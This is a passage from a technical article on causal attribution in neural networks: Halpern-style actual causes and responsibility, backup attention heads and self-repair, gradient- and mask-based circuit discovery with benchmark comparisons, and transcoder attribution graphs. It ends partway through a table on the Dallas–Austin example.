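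The answer also depends on which variables the causal model includes. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, argues that many apparent counterexamples fit two different stories, and that extra variables can distinguish the stories. For the forest fire, we can add variables for whether it started from lightning alone, the match alone, or both. The modified definition then counts the lightning and the match as separate causes. We can also use fewer variables, for example by treating p and b as a single copying unit. Silencing that unit reduces y to 0, so it is a but-for cause with no backup. Whether a network appears redundant can therefore depend on how finely we describe it.

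Witnesses can also involve situations that would never arise. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin then adds poison only to make the bodyguard look good, and would not have done so without the antidote. If one holds the poisoning fixed and removes the antidote, the victim dies, so all three versions count the antidote as a cause of survival. Most people would disagree, because the antidote only neutralised a danger that it had brought about. Halpern avoids this result by excluding witnesses that require a situation much less normal than the actual one. However, the same rule could exclude the witness that makes the primary unit a cause, because the units in the two-unit network are never both silent when s = 1 unless someone intervenes.

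### Degrees of responsibility

Under these definitions something either is or isn't a cause. In 2004, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure of degree. The degree of responsibility is 0 for anything that is not a cause. For a cause it is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables one must change before the outcome depends on that cause. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters in the majority is already decisive and has a degree of 1, while the five in the minority have a degree of 0. These degrees are not shares of the credit. They add up to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second.

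A neuron that fires when at least 6 of its 11 inputs are active works like a majority vote among 11 people. When all 11 inputs are active, ablating any one has no effect. Each still has a degree of responsibility of 1/6, because five others would have to be ablated before ablating it stopped the neuron from firing. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that this measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility.

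Versions of the measure differ for backups. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, a system for investigating accidents involving several AI agents, adapt it to the modified definition as

1 / (number of variables in the cause + number of witnesses).

This also gives 1/6 for the 11–0 vote, where any six voters together form a minimal cause and no witness is needed. It gives 1/2 for the primary unit in the two-unit network, because the cause has one variable and there is one witness. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives that unit 1, because the witness keeps its actual value and so doesn't count as a change. They get 1 for Suzy in the same way, but note that her degree falls to 1/2 if one rules out situations where Billy throws accurately and still misses.

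Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility an agent should expect an action to have, given what the agent believes beforehand. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. The parts of a network, such as attention heads, have no beliefs about the effects of their outputs, so only responsibility applies to them.

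### Backups in the indirect object circuit

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has four more groups of heads besides the three described earlier. For the Mary sentence, all seven work as follows:

| Group | Where the heads act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | The word after the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal a repetition |
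| Induction heads | The second "John" | Signal the same repetition by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | The end of the prompt | Use the signal to turn the name movers' attention away from John |
| Name movers | The end of the prompt | Attend mostly to Mary and copy her name to the output |
| Negative name movers | The end of the prompt | Lower the scores of the names they attend to |
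| Backup name movers | The end of the prompt | Copy Mary's name if the name movers are knocked out |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here John. Wang and colleagues suspect that the negative name movers make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

The duplicate token heads and induction heads look like a case of overdetermination, because both groups are active in the normal run and signal the same thing. It would be true overdetermination only if either group were enough on its own. The MLPs show more clearly that removing one component at a time can mislead. Knocking out any single MLP after the first left the model able to do the task, but knocking out all of those MLPs together made it fail.

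The name movers and their backups resemble the two-unit network. Wang and colleagues found that the backups normally do not move Mary's name to the output, but start to when the name movers are knocked out. They point out that this makes it hard to know when a circuit is complete, because knocking out some parts reveals further structure.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of self-repair in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it prompts that require factual knowledge, such as which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they first measured its direct effect, or how much its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. They then ablated the layer by substituting its values from 15 other prompts, and measured how much the logit changed. For most layers and prompts, the change was smaller than the direct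 effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

They traced the difference to changes in later layers. In their examples, after they ablated an important attention layer, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Later MLPs that normally lowered the answer's logit did so less. This self-repair, called the "Hydra effect", was only partial, and on average ablation still weakened the answer.

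This model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot explain why the model would have learned to keep backups. It is also unclear whether layer 20 restores the information that the ablated layer would have provided or only makes up for the lost effect on the logit.

Self-repair can reverse how two heads rank under ablation. Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit difference, but later heads restore 2.5 of that when it is ablated. Another head adds 1, and nothing compensates when it is ablated. Ablation gives the first head a score of 0.5 and the second a score of 1.

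### Scoring parts with witnesses

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, add witnesses to activation patching. With M now a set of heads and W a set of witnesses, the noising effect from the previous section becomes

effect of M given W = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′), W(x)).

The witnesses come later in the network and stay at their clean values, so they can't compensate. Without witnesses, GPT-2 small's name movers scored only 0.14, while its backup name movers scored 0.74. With witnesses, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

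The name movers' low score without witnesses fits the two-unit network, but the backups' scores do not, because a silent backup in that network scores zero with or without witnesses. The difference may arise because GPT-2's backups already help a little in the intact model, or because their corrupted values do harm. The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, so no name repeats, and a head that copies names might then copy "John".

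Researchers rarely know in advance which witnesses to use, and checking every possibility is not feasible. Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, notes that exact degrees of responsibility are intractable to compute even when every variable has only two values. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, ran an exact search over the inputs to small networks, with up to 28 variables. Each variable can be part of the cause, a witness or neither, so 28 variables have 3²⁸, or about 23 trillion, combinations. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 5 × 10⁶⁸. Even an exact search might not give a single answer, since 68.7% of the cases in Strobel, Azeem and Leue's study had more than one minimal cause.

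Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore average over many random choices. Each draw selects some heads to patch, pins some of the later ones as witnesses, and lets the rest of the network run normally. The average effect over these draws is the witness-integrated set effect, or WISE:

WISE = E[effect of M given W].

In the two-unit network, if half the draws pin the backup, the primary's average effect is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. A WISE score depends on how often the draws include the witnesses that matter, whereas under the modified definition one suitable set of witnesses is enough. Drawing whole sets of heads also helps because patching a primary and its backup together reveals their joint effect without any witness.

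### A learning method based on sets

Even sampling is slow for a large model, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues developed a learning method, JuntaLearner. It gives each head an adjustable score for how likely that head is to be selected. At each step, it adds random noise to the scores, patches the k heads with the highest results, and measures the effect on several pairs of prompts. It then adjusts the scores to make sets with large effects more likely. Training starts with large sets to find heads that matter in combination, then uses smaller sets to separate the important heads from the rest. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, k falls from 142 to 71, 43, 21 and then 7. The method ranks the heads using the adjustments recorded throughout training.

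They evaluated the resulting circuits on faithfulness and on two new measures. "Kill" is the damage done by patching a circuit, as a fraction of the damage done by patching every head:

kill = (drop from patching the circuit) / (drop from patching all heads).

For the published 26-head circuit, the drops of 4.75 and 3.68 in the previous section give a kill of about 1.29. "Net" measures whether the damage is specific to one task. It equals the kill on that task, capped at 1, minus the average kill on the model's other tasks, where any improvement counts as zero. A circuit with a kill of 0.9 on its own task and an average of 0.3 on the others has a net of 0.6.

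The experiments covered GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks: the indirect object task, subject–verb agreement, two-digit addition, continuing a repeated list of words, and remembering which object is in which box. The scores below are means over all 15 model–task combinations. Each score also averages over circuits of different sizes, with more weight on small ones.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
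|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching each head separately | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, another learned ranking | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The top row somewhat overstates JuntaLearner's performance, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose its settings using the same scores that the table reports. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner scores only slightly higher than patching each head separately. Its clearest advantage is on the largest model, where it scored higher than the other methods on all three measures, averaged across tasks. It was also faster on that model, taking 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, while patching every head took 97. On the two smaller models it was 2 to 8 times slower.

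Witnesses contributed little to these results, and none of the three standard settings uses them. Pinning all the available witnesses lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama, while on Qwen3 it improved net but lowered kill and faithfulness. Starting with large sets instead of training on single heads helped on every model and measure. This suggests that patching heads together was enough to handle most of the redundancy in these tasks. The main experiments considered only attention heads, so they can't show whether MLPs compensate in the way McGrath and colleagues observed.

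### Whether a silent backup deserves credit

An explanation of a single output should give no credit to a truly silent backup. Like Billy's rock, the backup would have produced the outcome in other circumstances but didn't in these. The modified definition gives the same result in the two-unit network, and WISE moves GPT-2's scores in the same direction by ranking the name movers first.

If the aim is to disable a behaviour, the circuit has to include the backup, because removing the primary alone leaves the behaviour in place. This may be why witnesses tended to lower kill scores. Pinning a backup during training makes the method less likely to select it, but the backup can then take over in the kill test. A backup also helps explain why a behaviour is reliable. Chockler and Halpern propose using degrees of responsibility to measure a system's fault tolerance, since low degrees for all its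 parts mean that it can survive several failures.

A backup can therefore help explain how the model handles a task without helping to explain why it wrote "Mary" on one prompt. Given their score of 0.60 with witnesses, it is also uncertain whether GPT-2's backups contribute nothing when the model is intact. Measuring their direct effects before anything is ablated, as McGrath and colleagues did for whole layers, would show how much they contribute.

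## Scoring thousands of parts at once

Patching one attention head takes one forward pass (one run of the model) per pair of prompts. Patching each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads on 100 pairs therefore takes about 100,000 passes, and patching each of its roughly 459,000 MLP neurons would take about 46 million. Finding redundant causes can take far more, because it can require testing sets of units, and n units form 2ⁿ sets. Testing every set of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take about 2 × 10⁴³ passes per pair. Researchers therefore score all the units at once, either by estimating their effects from gradients or by training a ranking.

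### Estimating effects from gradients

The gradient of the logit difference with respect to an activation is the rate at which the logit difference changes when that activation changes slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes this rate for every activation in a single backward pass, which takes only a few times as much computation as a forward pass.

Let m(v) be the logit difference when a unit has the value v and the rest of the network runs normally on the clean prompt. If v′ is the unit's value on the corrupted prompt, and m is close to a straight line between the two values, then

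m(v′) ≈ m(v) + (v′ − v) × ∂m/∂v,

and rearranging gives an estimate of the noising effect:

m(v) − m(v′) ≈ (v − v′) × ∂m/∂v.

For example, if an activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. A head outputs a list of numbers, so its estimated effect is the sum of these products over the list. Two forward passes give every unit's values on both prompts, and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so three passes are enough for any number of units. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) trace this method to a 2017 paper that called it "input times gradient", and note that interpretability researchers later rediscovered it as "attribution patching".

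The estimate fails when m is not linear between the two values. If a head already puts 99% of its attention on one token, small changes hardly affect where it attends, so the gradient is close to zero. Replacing the whole activation could still redirect its attention completely.

A simple function shows the same problem. Let y = min(1, a + b), with a and b both equal to 1. The sum is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so a small change in a has no effect on y and the gradient is 0. Setting a to 0 has no effect either, because b alone keeps y at 1. The same holds for b. Both the gradient and single ablation therefore give a and b a score of 0, although y would be 0 if both were set to 0.

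### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input:

score of a = (a − baseline value of a) × (average of ∂y/∂a along the line).

With (0, 0) as the baseline, a and b both equal t as t goes from 0 to 1, and y = min(1, 2t). The gradient of y with respect to a is 1 until t reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5. The same is true for b, so each scores 0.5, and the scores add up to 1, the total change in y. The choice of baseline matters as much here as the choice of corrupted prompt does in patching. With (0, 1) as the baseline, y equals 1 along the whole line, so both scores are 0.

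Integrated gradients can also give the same scores to very different structures. Compare the function above, in which either unit is enough, with max(0, a + b − 1), which needs both:

| Method, at a = b = 1 | Either is enough: min(1, a + b) | Both are needed: max(0, a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Ablating one unit | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

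In a language model, the line usually runs from the input vectors of the corrupted prompt to those of the clean one. Researchers run the model on several blends of the two and average the gradients. A common version multiplies the average by the unit's total change between the prompts. Arora and colleagues point out that this is not quite correct for units inside the network, because a unit's activation need not change at a constant rate along the line. The correct version, conductance, multiplies the gradient at each step by the unit's change during that step. In their tests the two versions agreed closely. Both need a backward pass for every blend. Expected gradients, another variant, takes less compute because it uses only one randomly chosen blend per prompt pair and relies on averaging over many pairs.

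### Connections and relevance

Scores for heads don't show how the heads are connected. Path patching can measure the effect of one head through another, but only one pair at a time. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of all the connections, or edges, from the same three passes. The score for the edge from component u to a later component v is

(u(x) − u(x′)) · ∂m/∂(input of v).

The first factor is the difference between what u writes to the residual stream on the clean and corrupted prompts. The second is how strongly the logit difference responds to a change in what v reads. Multiplying them works because u's contribution is a separate term in what v reads, which is also why path patching works. EAP-IG, a variant that Hanna and colleagues published in 2024, averages the second factor over blends of the two prompts, as integrated gradients does.

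Layer-wise relevance propagation changes the backward pass instead. It distributes credit backwards from the output, using rules meant to keep the total constant from layer to layer. Input times gradient doesn't keep the total constant when the network multiplies two quantities. In 2 × 3 = 6, each factor multiplied by its own gradient gives 6, for a total of 12. Relevance propagation can give each factor half the credit, or 3. Other rules treat part of a calculation as a fixed number, so that credit passes through the calculation as if it were linear.

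These rules can hide real causes. RelP, a version for transformers, treats the attention pattern as fixed, so the S-inhibition heads in the Mary circuit get no credit for changing where the name movers attend. Another version, AttnLRP, splits the credit between the attention pattern and the information the head copies.

### An impossibility theorem

Integrated gradients is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the difference between the output at the baseline and the output at the actual input. It is also linear: if the output is a sum of several functions, a unit's score is the sum of its scores for each function. In 2024, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that any attribution method with both properties can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model's output would respond to changes near the actual input.

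The table above shows how this can happen. Someone who knows only that a and b each scored 0.5 can't tell whether switching off a would change the output.

The theorem shows that these methods can fail, not that they fail on every network. It covers only questions about what would happen if the input were slightly different. It doesn't cover methods that lack one of the two properties, but those aren't necessarily reliable either. Input times gradient, for example, is not complete, and its scores of 0 and 0 are no better a guide to what a and b do together. According to Arora and colleagues, Bilodeau and colleagues recommended optimising directly for the task that the attribution is supposed to serve.

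### Learning which units to keep

Mask learning follows that approach. Each unit gets a mask value α between 0 and 1. At 1 the unit computes its output as usual, and at 0 it takes the value it had on the corrupted prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts the mask values to preserve the behaviour while keeping few units:

loss = (loss on the task) + λ × (number of units kept).

The penalty λ needs careful tuning, and training can be unstable because a unit that is simply on or off has no useful gradient. Each run also produces a circuit of only one size, so researchers have to train again with different penalties to compare sizes. This took Arora and colleagues about 50 times as much computation as their own method. The separate runs mostly agreed. For two mask-learning methods, on average 97% and 90% of the units in a smaller circuit were also in the larger ones, which supports the idea that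 one ranking can represent circuits of every size.

Matryoshka Attribution, named after the Russian nesting dolls, learns such a ranking in a single run. Every unit starts with a score of 0, and each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a budget k at random, from 1 to one less than the number of units.
2. Draw a pair of prompts.
3. Give each unit the mask value α = σ(s + c), where s is its score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant c is the same for all units, and its value makes the mask values add up to k.
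4. Run the model on the clean prompt, replacing each unit's output with α × (what it computes now) + (1 − α) × (its value on the corrupted prompt).
5. Measure the logit difference, and use backpropagation to adjust the scores so that it rises.

Suppose three units have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With a budget of 1, their mask values are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With a budget of 2, they are about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every value rises with the budget, and the order stays the same. After training, the k units with the highest scores form the circuit of size k, so smaller circuits are nested inside larger ones.

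At the first step all the scores are equal, so every unit is the same mixture of clean and corrupted. Arora and colleagues prove that, with plain gradient descent, the expected result of this step is a version of integrated gradients that gives more weight to the middle of the line and subtracts the average score. Later steps differ because the low-ranked units are by then mostly corrupted. The method therefore measures a unit's effect when the important units are working and most of the others are corrupted, which is the setting that matters for a small circuit.

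The method is also neither complete nor linear, so Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply. Adding 10 to every score changes c but not the mask values, so the total of the scores is meaningless and only their order matters. The order can't distinguish the two functions in the earlier table, since a and b would tie in both. Comparing how well circuits of each size perform does distinguish them, because keeping one unit is enough for the first function but the second needs both.

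Matryoshka Attribution is also limited to learning one ranking for a whole set of prompts. It can identify units that matter for the indirect object task in general, whereas a gradient method can also score the units for a single sentence.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, in 2025 to compare such methods on the same tasks. One part of it tests methods that find circuits. It has 12 combinations of task and model:

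| Task | Models |
|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Addition and subtraction (two tasks) | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Simple multiple-choice questions | Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Science questions, easy set | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Science questions, harder set | Llama-3.1-8B |

A method ranks the units, which can be whole components (attention heads, MLPs and the input) or the edges between them. The benchmark keeps the top k units, replaces the rest with their values on a corrupted prompt, and measures

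faithfulness(k) = (D(k) − D(none)) / (D(all) − D(none)),

where D is the average logit difference with that many units kept. If D is 4 for the full model and −2 with everything corrupted, a circuit with a logit difference of 2.5 has a faithfulness of 4.5/6, or 0.75.

The benchmark plots faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the units to all of them. Its main summary is the area under this curve, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR). Half of the area comes from circuits that contain more than half of the units, so even a random ranking scores about 0.25. Arora and colleagues add a second measure, compactness, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, averaged over sizes on a logarithmic scale so that small circuits count for more.

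These are their results for whole components on the benchmark's validation data, averaged over the 12 combinations. The passes are forward passes for patching and backward passes for the other methods:

| Method | Passes per task | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching each component (noising) | 63,000–144,000 | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Input times gradient | 100–1,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 500–5,000 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
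| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1,000–10,000 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Expected gradients | 100–1,000 | 1.31 | 0.46 |
| AttnLRP | 100–1,000 | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Differentiable binary masking | 3,000 | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 500 | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Integrated gradients with 10 steps scored higher than exact patching, even though researchers often use gradients as a substitute for patching that takes less compute. Redundancy is a likely reason. Patching one component leaves all the others intact, including any that can compensate for it, while integrated gradients also measures effects when the whole input is partly corrupted, which may weaken those backups. Most of Matryoshka's advantage in CPR came from training. A version without it scored 1.33, about the same as expected gradients.

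As expected, fixing the attention pattern hurt RelP on GPT-2 small's indirect object task. RelP scored 0.25 with the pattern fixed, no better than a random ranking, and 1.41 when Arora and colleagues let credit flow through it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same change lowered the score from 1.11 to 0.41, so fixing the pattern can't be the method's only limitation.

Other researchers have improved results by combining methods. In a competition based on the benchmark, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged each edge's scores from different methods, or took the highest or lowest score. They also used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower mask-learning method. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the most effective strategies included combining methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions.

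In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that Matryoshka Attribution ranked first on the benchmark's official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set. With edges as the units, its average CPR was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

### When a circuit outperforms the model

A ranking whose circuits matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. A score of 5.6 therefore means the circuits exaggerate the model's preference. In the example above, where the logit difference is 4 for the full model and −2 when everything is corrupted, a faithfulness of 5.6 would mean a logit difference of 31.6.

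Circuits can overshoot in this way because some units reduce the model's preference for the right answer. For example, a circuit that leaves out GPT-2 small's negative name movers can favor Mary more strongly than the full model does. Matryoshka Attribution trains its ranking to raise the logit difference, which rewards leaving such units out. It has more ways to do this when it ranks edges instead of whole components. On GPT-2 small's indirect object task, the method's CPR was 1.83 with components and 10.59 with edges.

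The benchmark's other summary, the integrated circuit–model distance (CMD), penalises faithfulness above 1. It is the area between the faithfulness curve and a flat line at 1, so lower is better. Suppose one ranking has a faithfulness of 1 at every circuit size. Another has a faithfulness of 3 for every circuit up to half the units, falling steadily to 1 when all the units are included. The second ranking has a better CPR than the first (2.5 compared with 1) but a worse CMD (1.5 compared with 0).

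The ranking also reversed between metrics for real circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared Matryoshka's published circuits with those from one untuned run of JuntaLearner on the benchmark's public test data, using whole components. Matryoshka had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot. But JuntaLearner scored higher on 1 − CMD, where higher is better, with a total of 9.1 over the 12 combinations, compared with 1.0 for Matryoshka.

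Vaidyanathan and colleagues also use a third summary, the circuit recognition score (CRS). It caps faithfulness at 1, so overshoot neither raises nor lowers the score, and it averages over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. Matryoshka did better than JuntaLearner on CRS because it recovered the behaviour with smaller circuits. Overshoot therefore doesn't fully explain Matryoshka's lead on the benchmark.

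Size can change the verdict even when there is little overshoot. In an example from Qwen3-1.7B, one ranking recovered subject–verb agreement with very small circuits. Another recovered nothing until the circuit included about 1% of the heads, and then overshot slightly:

| Ranking | CPR | 1 − CMD | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers early | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Recovers late, then overshoots | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

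The late ranking scores best on the first two measures because both give little weight to small circuits, even though the goal is usually to find a small circuit.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge both problems with CPR, and their compactness results show how much they matter. These are the edge results for GPT-2 small's indirect object task:

| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 2.02 | 0.90 |
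| Edge pruning | 3.17 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka, all budgets equally likely | 10.59 | 0.74 |
| Matryoshka, small budgets more likely | 10.19 | 0.96 |

With its standard settings, Matryoshka had five times the CPR of EAP-IG but was worse at finding small circuits that favor the right name. Sampling small budgets more often fixed this and lowered CPR only slightly.

The choice of summary depends on the purpose of the attribution. CPR is reasonable for finding units that support an answer, since a high score shows that the ranking separates them from units that oppose it. CMD is more suitable for explaining why GPT-2 small preferred Mary by an average of 3.56. A circuit that prefers Mary by 30 leaves out the units that kept the preference down to 3.56, and those units also helped cause that output.

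## Learned features and attribution graphs

The methods in the previous section rank attention heads, MLPs and the connections between them. A high rank shows where a contribution came from but not what information it carried, and the same head can take part in many unrelated behaviours. Neurons are smaller units, but a single neuron often does this as well. If superposition is the reason, researchers have to find the directions that represent separate features before they can attribute outputs to them. They look for these directions by training a second, more interpretable model on the activations of the first.

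### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, learns to rebuild an activation from a small number of active parts. Given an activation h, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The encoder multiplies h by a matrix, adds a constant, and uses the ReLU function to turn every negative result into zero. Each number in z is the activation of one learned feature. The decoder gives each of these features a direction (a column of W_dec) and adds up the directions in proportion to the activations. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise

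loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …),

which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty that pushes most of the activations to zero. An SAE usually has many more features than h has dimensions, so without the penalty it could add them up to h in endless ways. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, a study of image generators, used 49,152 features for activations of 3,072 numbers. Raising λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

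Researchers then label the features, usually by reading the texts that activate each one most strongly. The loss used to learn the features does not depend on their meaning or on the model's output. A learned feature may therefore not be something the model uses, and it needs the same causal tests as any other unit.

### Transcoders

Circuits are hard to trace with SAEs. Thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, lie between an SAE feature before an MLP and one after it. The effect of the first feature on the second therefore changes with the input, and researchers have to estimate it again for each input.

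A transcoder avoids this by imitating the MLP. It has the same kind of encoder and decoder, but it takes the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …).

A transcoder's features can replace the MLP's neurons. If feature s writes the direction d into the residual stream, and a later feature t reads the direction e from it, the direct connection between them has the weight d · e on every input. Mazur and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders with identical architectures and found that, with the same number of active features, the transcoders reproduced MLP outputs as well as the SAEs or slightly better. This is a good result for transcoders, because each SAE received as input the same MLP output it had to reproduce.

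Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, work from the AI company Anthropic, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature still reads from the stream at one layer, but it can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted MLP output at layer n is

ŷ(n) = W(1→n) a(1) + W(2→n) a(2) + … + W(n→n) a(n),

where a(k) holds the activations of the features that read at layer k, and W(k→n) is their decoder for layer n. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a penalty for each active feature of

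λ tanh(c × size of everything the feature writes × its activation).

The function tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty comes closer to counting active features than to adding up their activations.

Transcoders that write to several layers produce shorter circuits. Models often repeat or strengthen the same information layer after layer, and separate transcoders learn a new copy of the feature each time. With the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at layer 1. But the shorter chain can be less accurate. Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other in the per-layer version but not in the cross-layer version. If they also reinforce each other in the original model, the simpler circuit misrepresents how the model reached its answer, even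 though it gives the same answer.

Cross-layer transcoders also take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues trained versions with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Academic groups can now train smaller ones. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters in 17 hours on eight GPUs.

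### Building a graph for one prompt

A replacement model is the original model with transcoders in place of its MLPs. In the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next word matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had chosen prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the test left out the easiest words. Still, errors build up from layer to layer, and a replacement whose prediction differs from the original's half the time is weak evidence about why the original gave a particular answer.

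They therefore build a local replacement model, which is valid for one prompt only:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its activations.
2. Replace each MLP with the transcoder's features.
3. At every layer and token, add back the error, MLP(x) − TC(x), as a fixed list of numbers.
4. Freeze the attention patterns, so that each head attends exactly where it did in the original run.
5. Freeze the normalisation. Each layer divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before reading it, and this divisor now keeps its saved value.

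Step 3 guarantees that the result reproduces the original's output exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way. The result is simpler than the original because the only nonlinear step left is the one that turns each feature on or off.

An attribution graph shows how the parts of this local model affect one another. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the scores of likely output words. The edge from a source s to a target t is

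edge = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t).

The weight adds up every linear route from what s writes to what t reads, including routes through attention heads. This is the "input times gradient" from the previous section, but here it is exact because everything between two features is linear. Apart from constants, the weights of the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, its value before ReLU or a similar threshold.

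Suppose that a graph has a "Dallas" feature with an activation of 4, a "Texas" feature, and the logit for "Austin". An error node also feeds the "Texas" feature:

| From | To | Activation × weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | "Texas" feature | 4 × 0.5 | 2 |
| Error node | "Texas" feature | (fixed) | 2 |
| "Dallas" feature | "Austin" logit | 4 × 0.25 | 1 |
| "Texas" feature | "Austin" logit | 4 × 0.75 | 3 |

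The "Texas" feature receives 2 + 2, so its activation is 4, and the logit is 1 + 3 = 4. Removing the "Dallas" feature would lower "Texas" to 2 and the logit to 1.5. That is a total effect of 2.5, of which 1 is direct and 1.5 goes through "Texas". Removing the "Texas" feature would lower the logit by 3. The two effects add up to more than 4 because both include the 1.5 that goes from "Dallas" through "Texas". The half of the "Texas" activation that doesn't come from "Dallas" comes from the error node, and the graph doesn't show what that node represents.

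Real graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so researchers prune them. They first divide the edges into each node by their total, ignoring signs. In the example, "Austin" gets 25% of its input from "Dallas" and 75% from "Texas", and "Texas" gets half of its input from "Dallas". The influence of "Dallas" on the output, summed over both paths, is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625.

This equals its share of the logit here (2.5 out of 4), but only because all the edges are positive. In a real graph, two paths that cancel each other would both count as influence. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that together have about 80% of the influence, and then the edges that have about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves one node in ten and about one edge in 500.

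Finally, the researchers group similar features by hand into "supernodes". When the model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "Digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three features as one unit. Grouping makes a graph readable, but what counts as a cause then depends partly on a person's judgement.

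### Does the model think of Texas?

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state and then looked up its capital, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained two parallel paths from "Dallas" to "Austin". In one, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for saying the name of a capital to promote "Austin". The other went directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

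The researchers labelled and grouped the features before running any interventions. They then inhibited one group at a time in the original model:

| Inhibited group | Effect on other features | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
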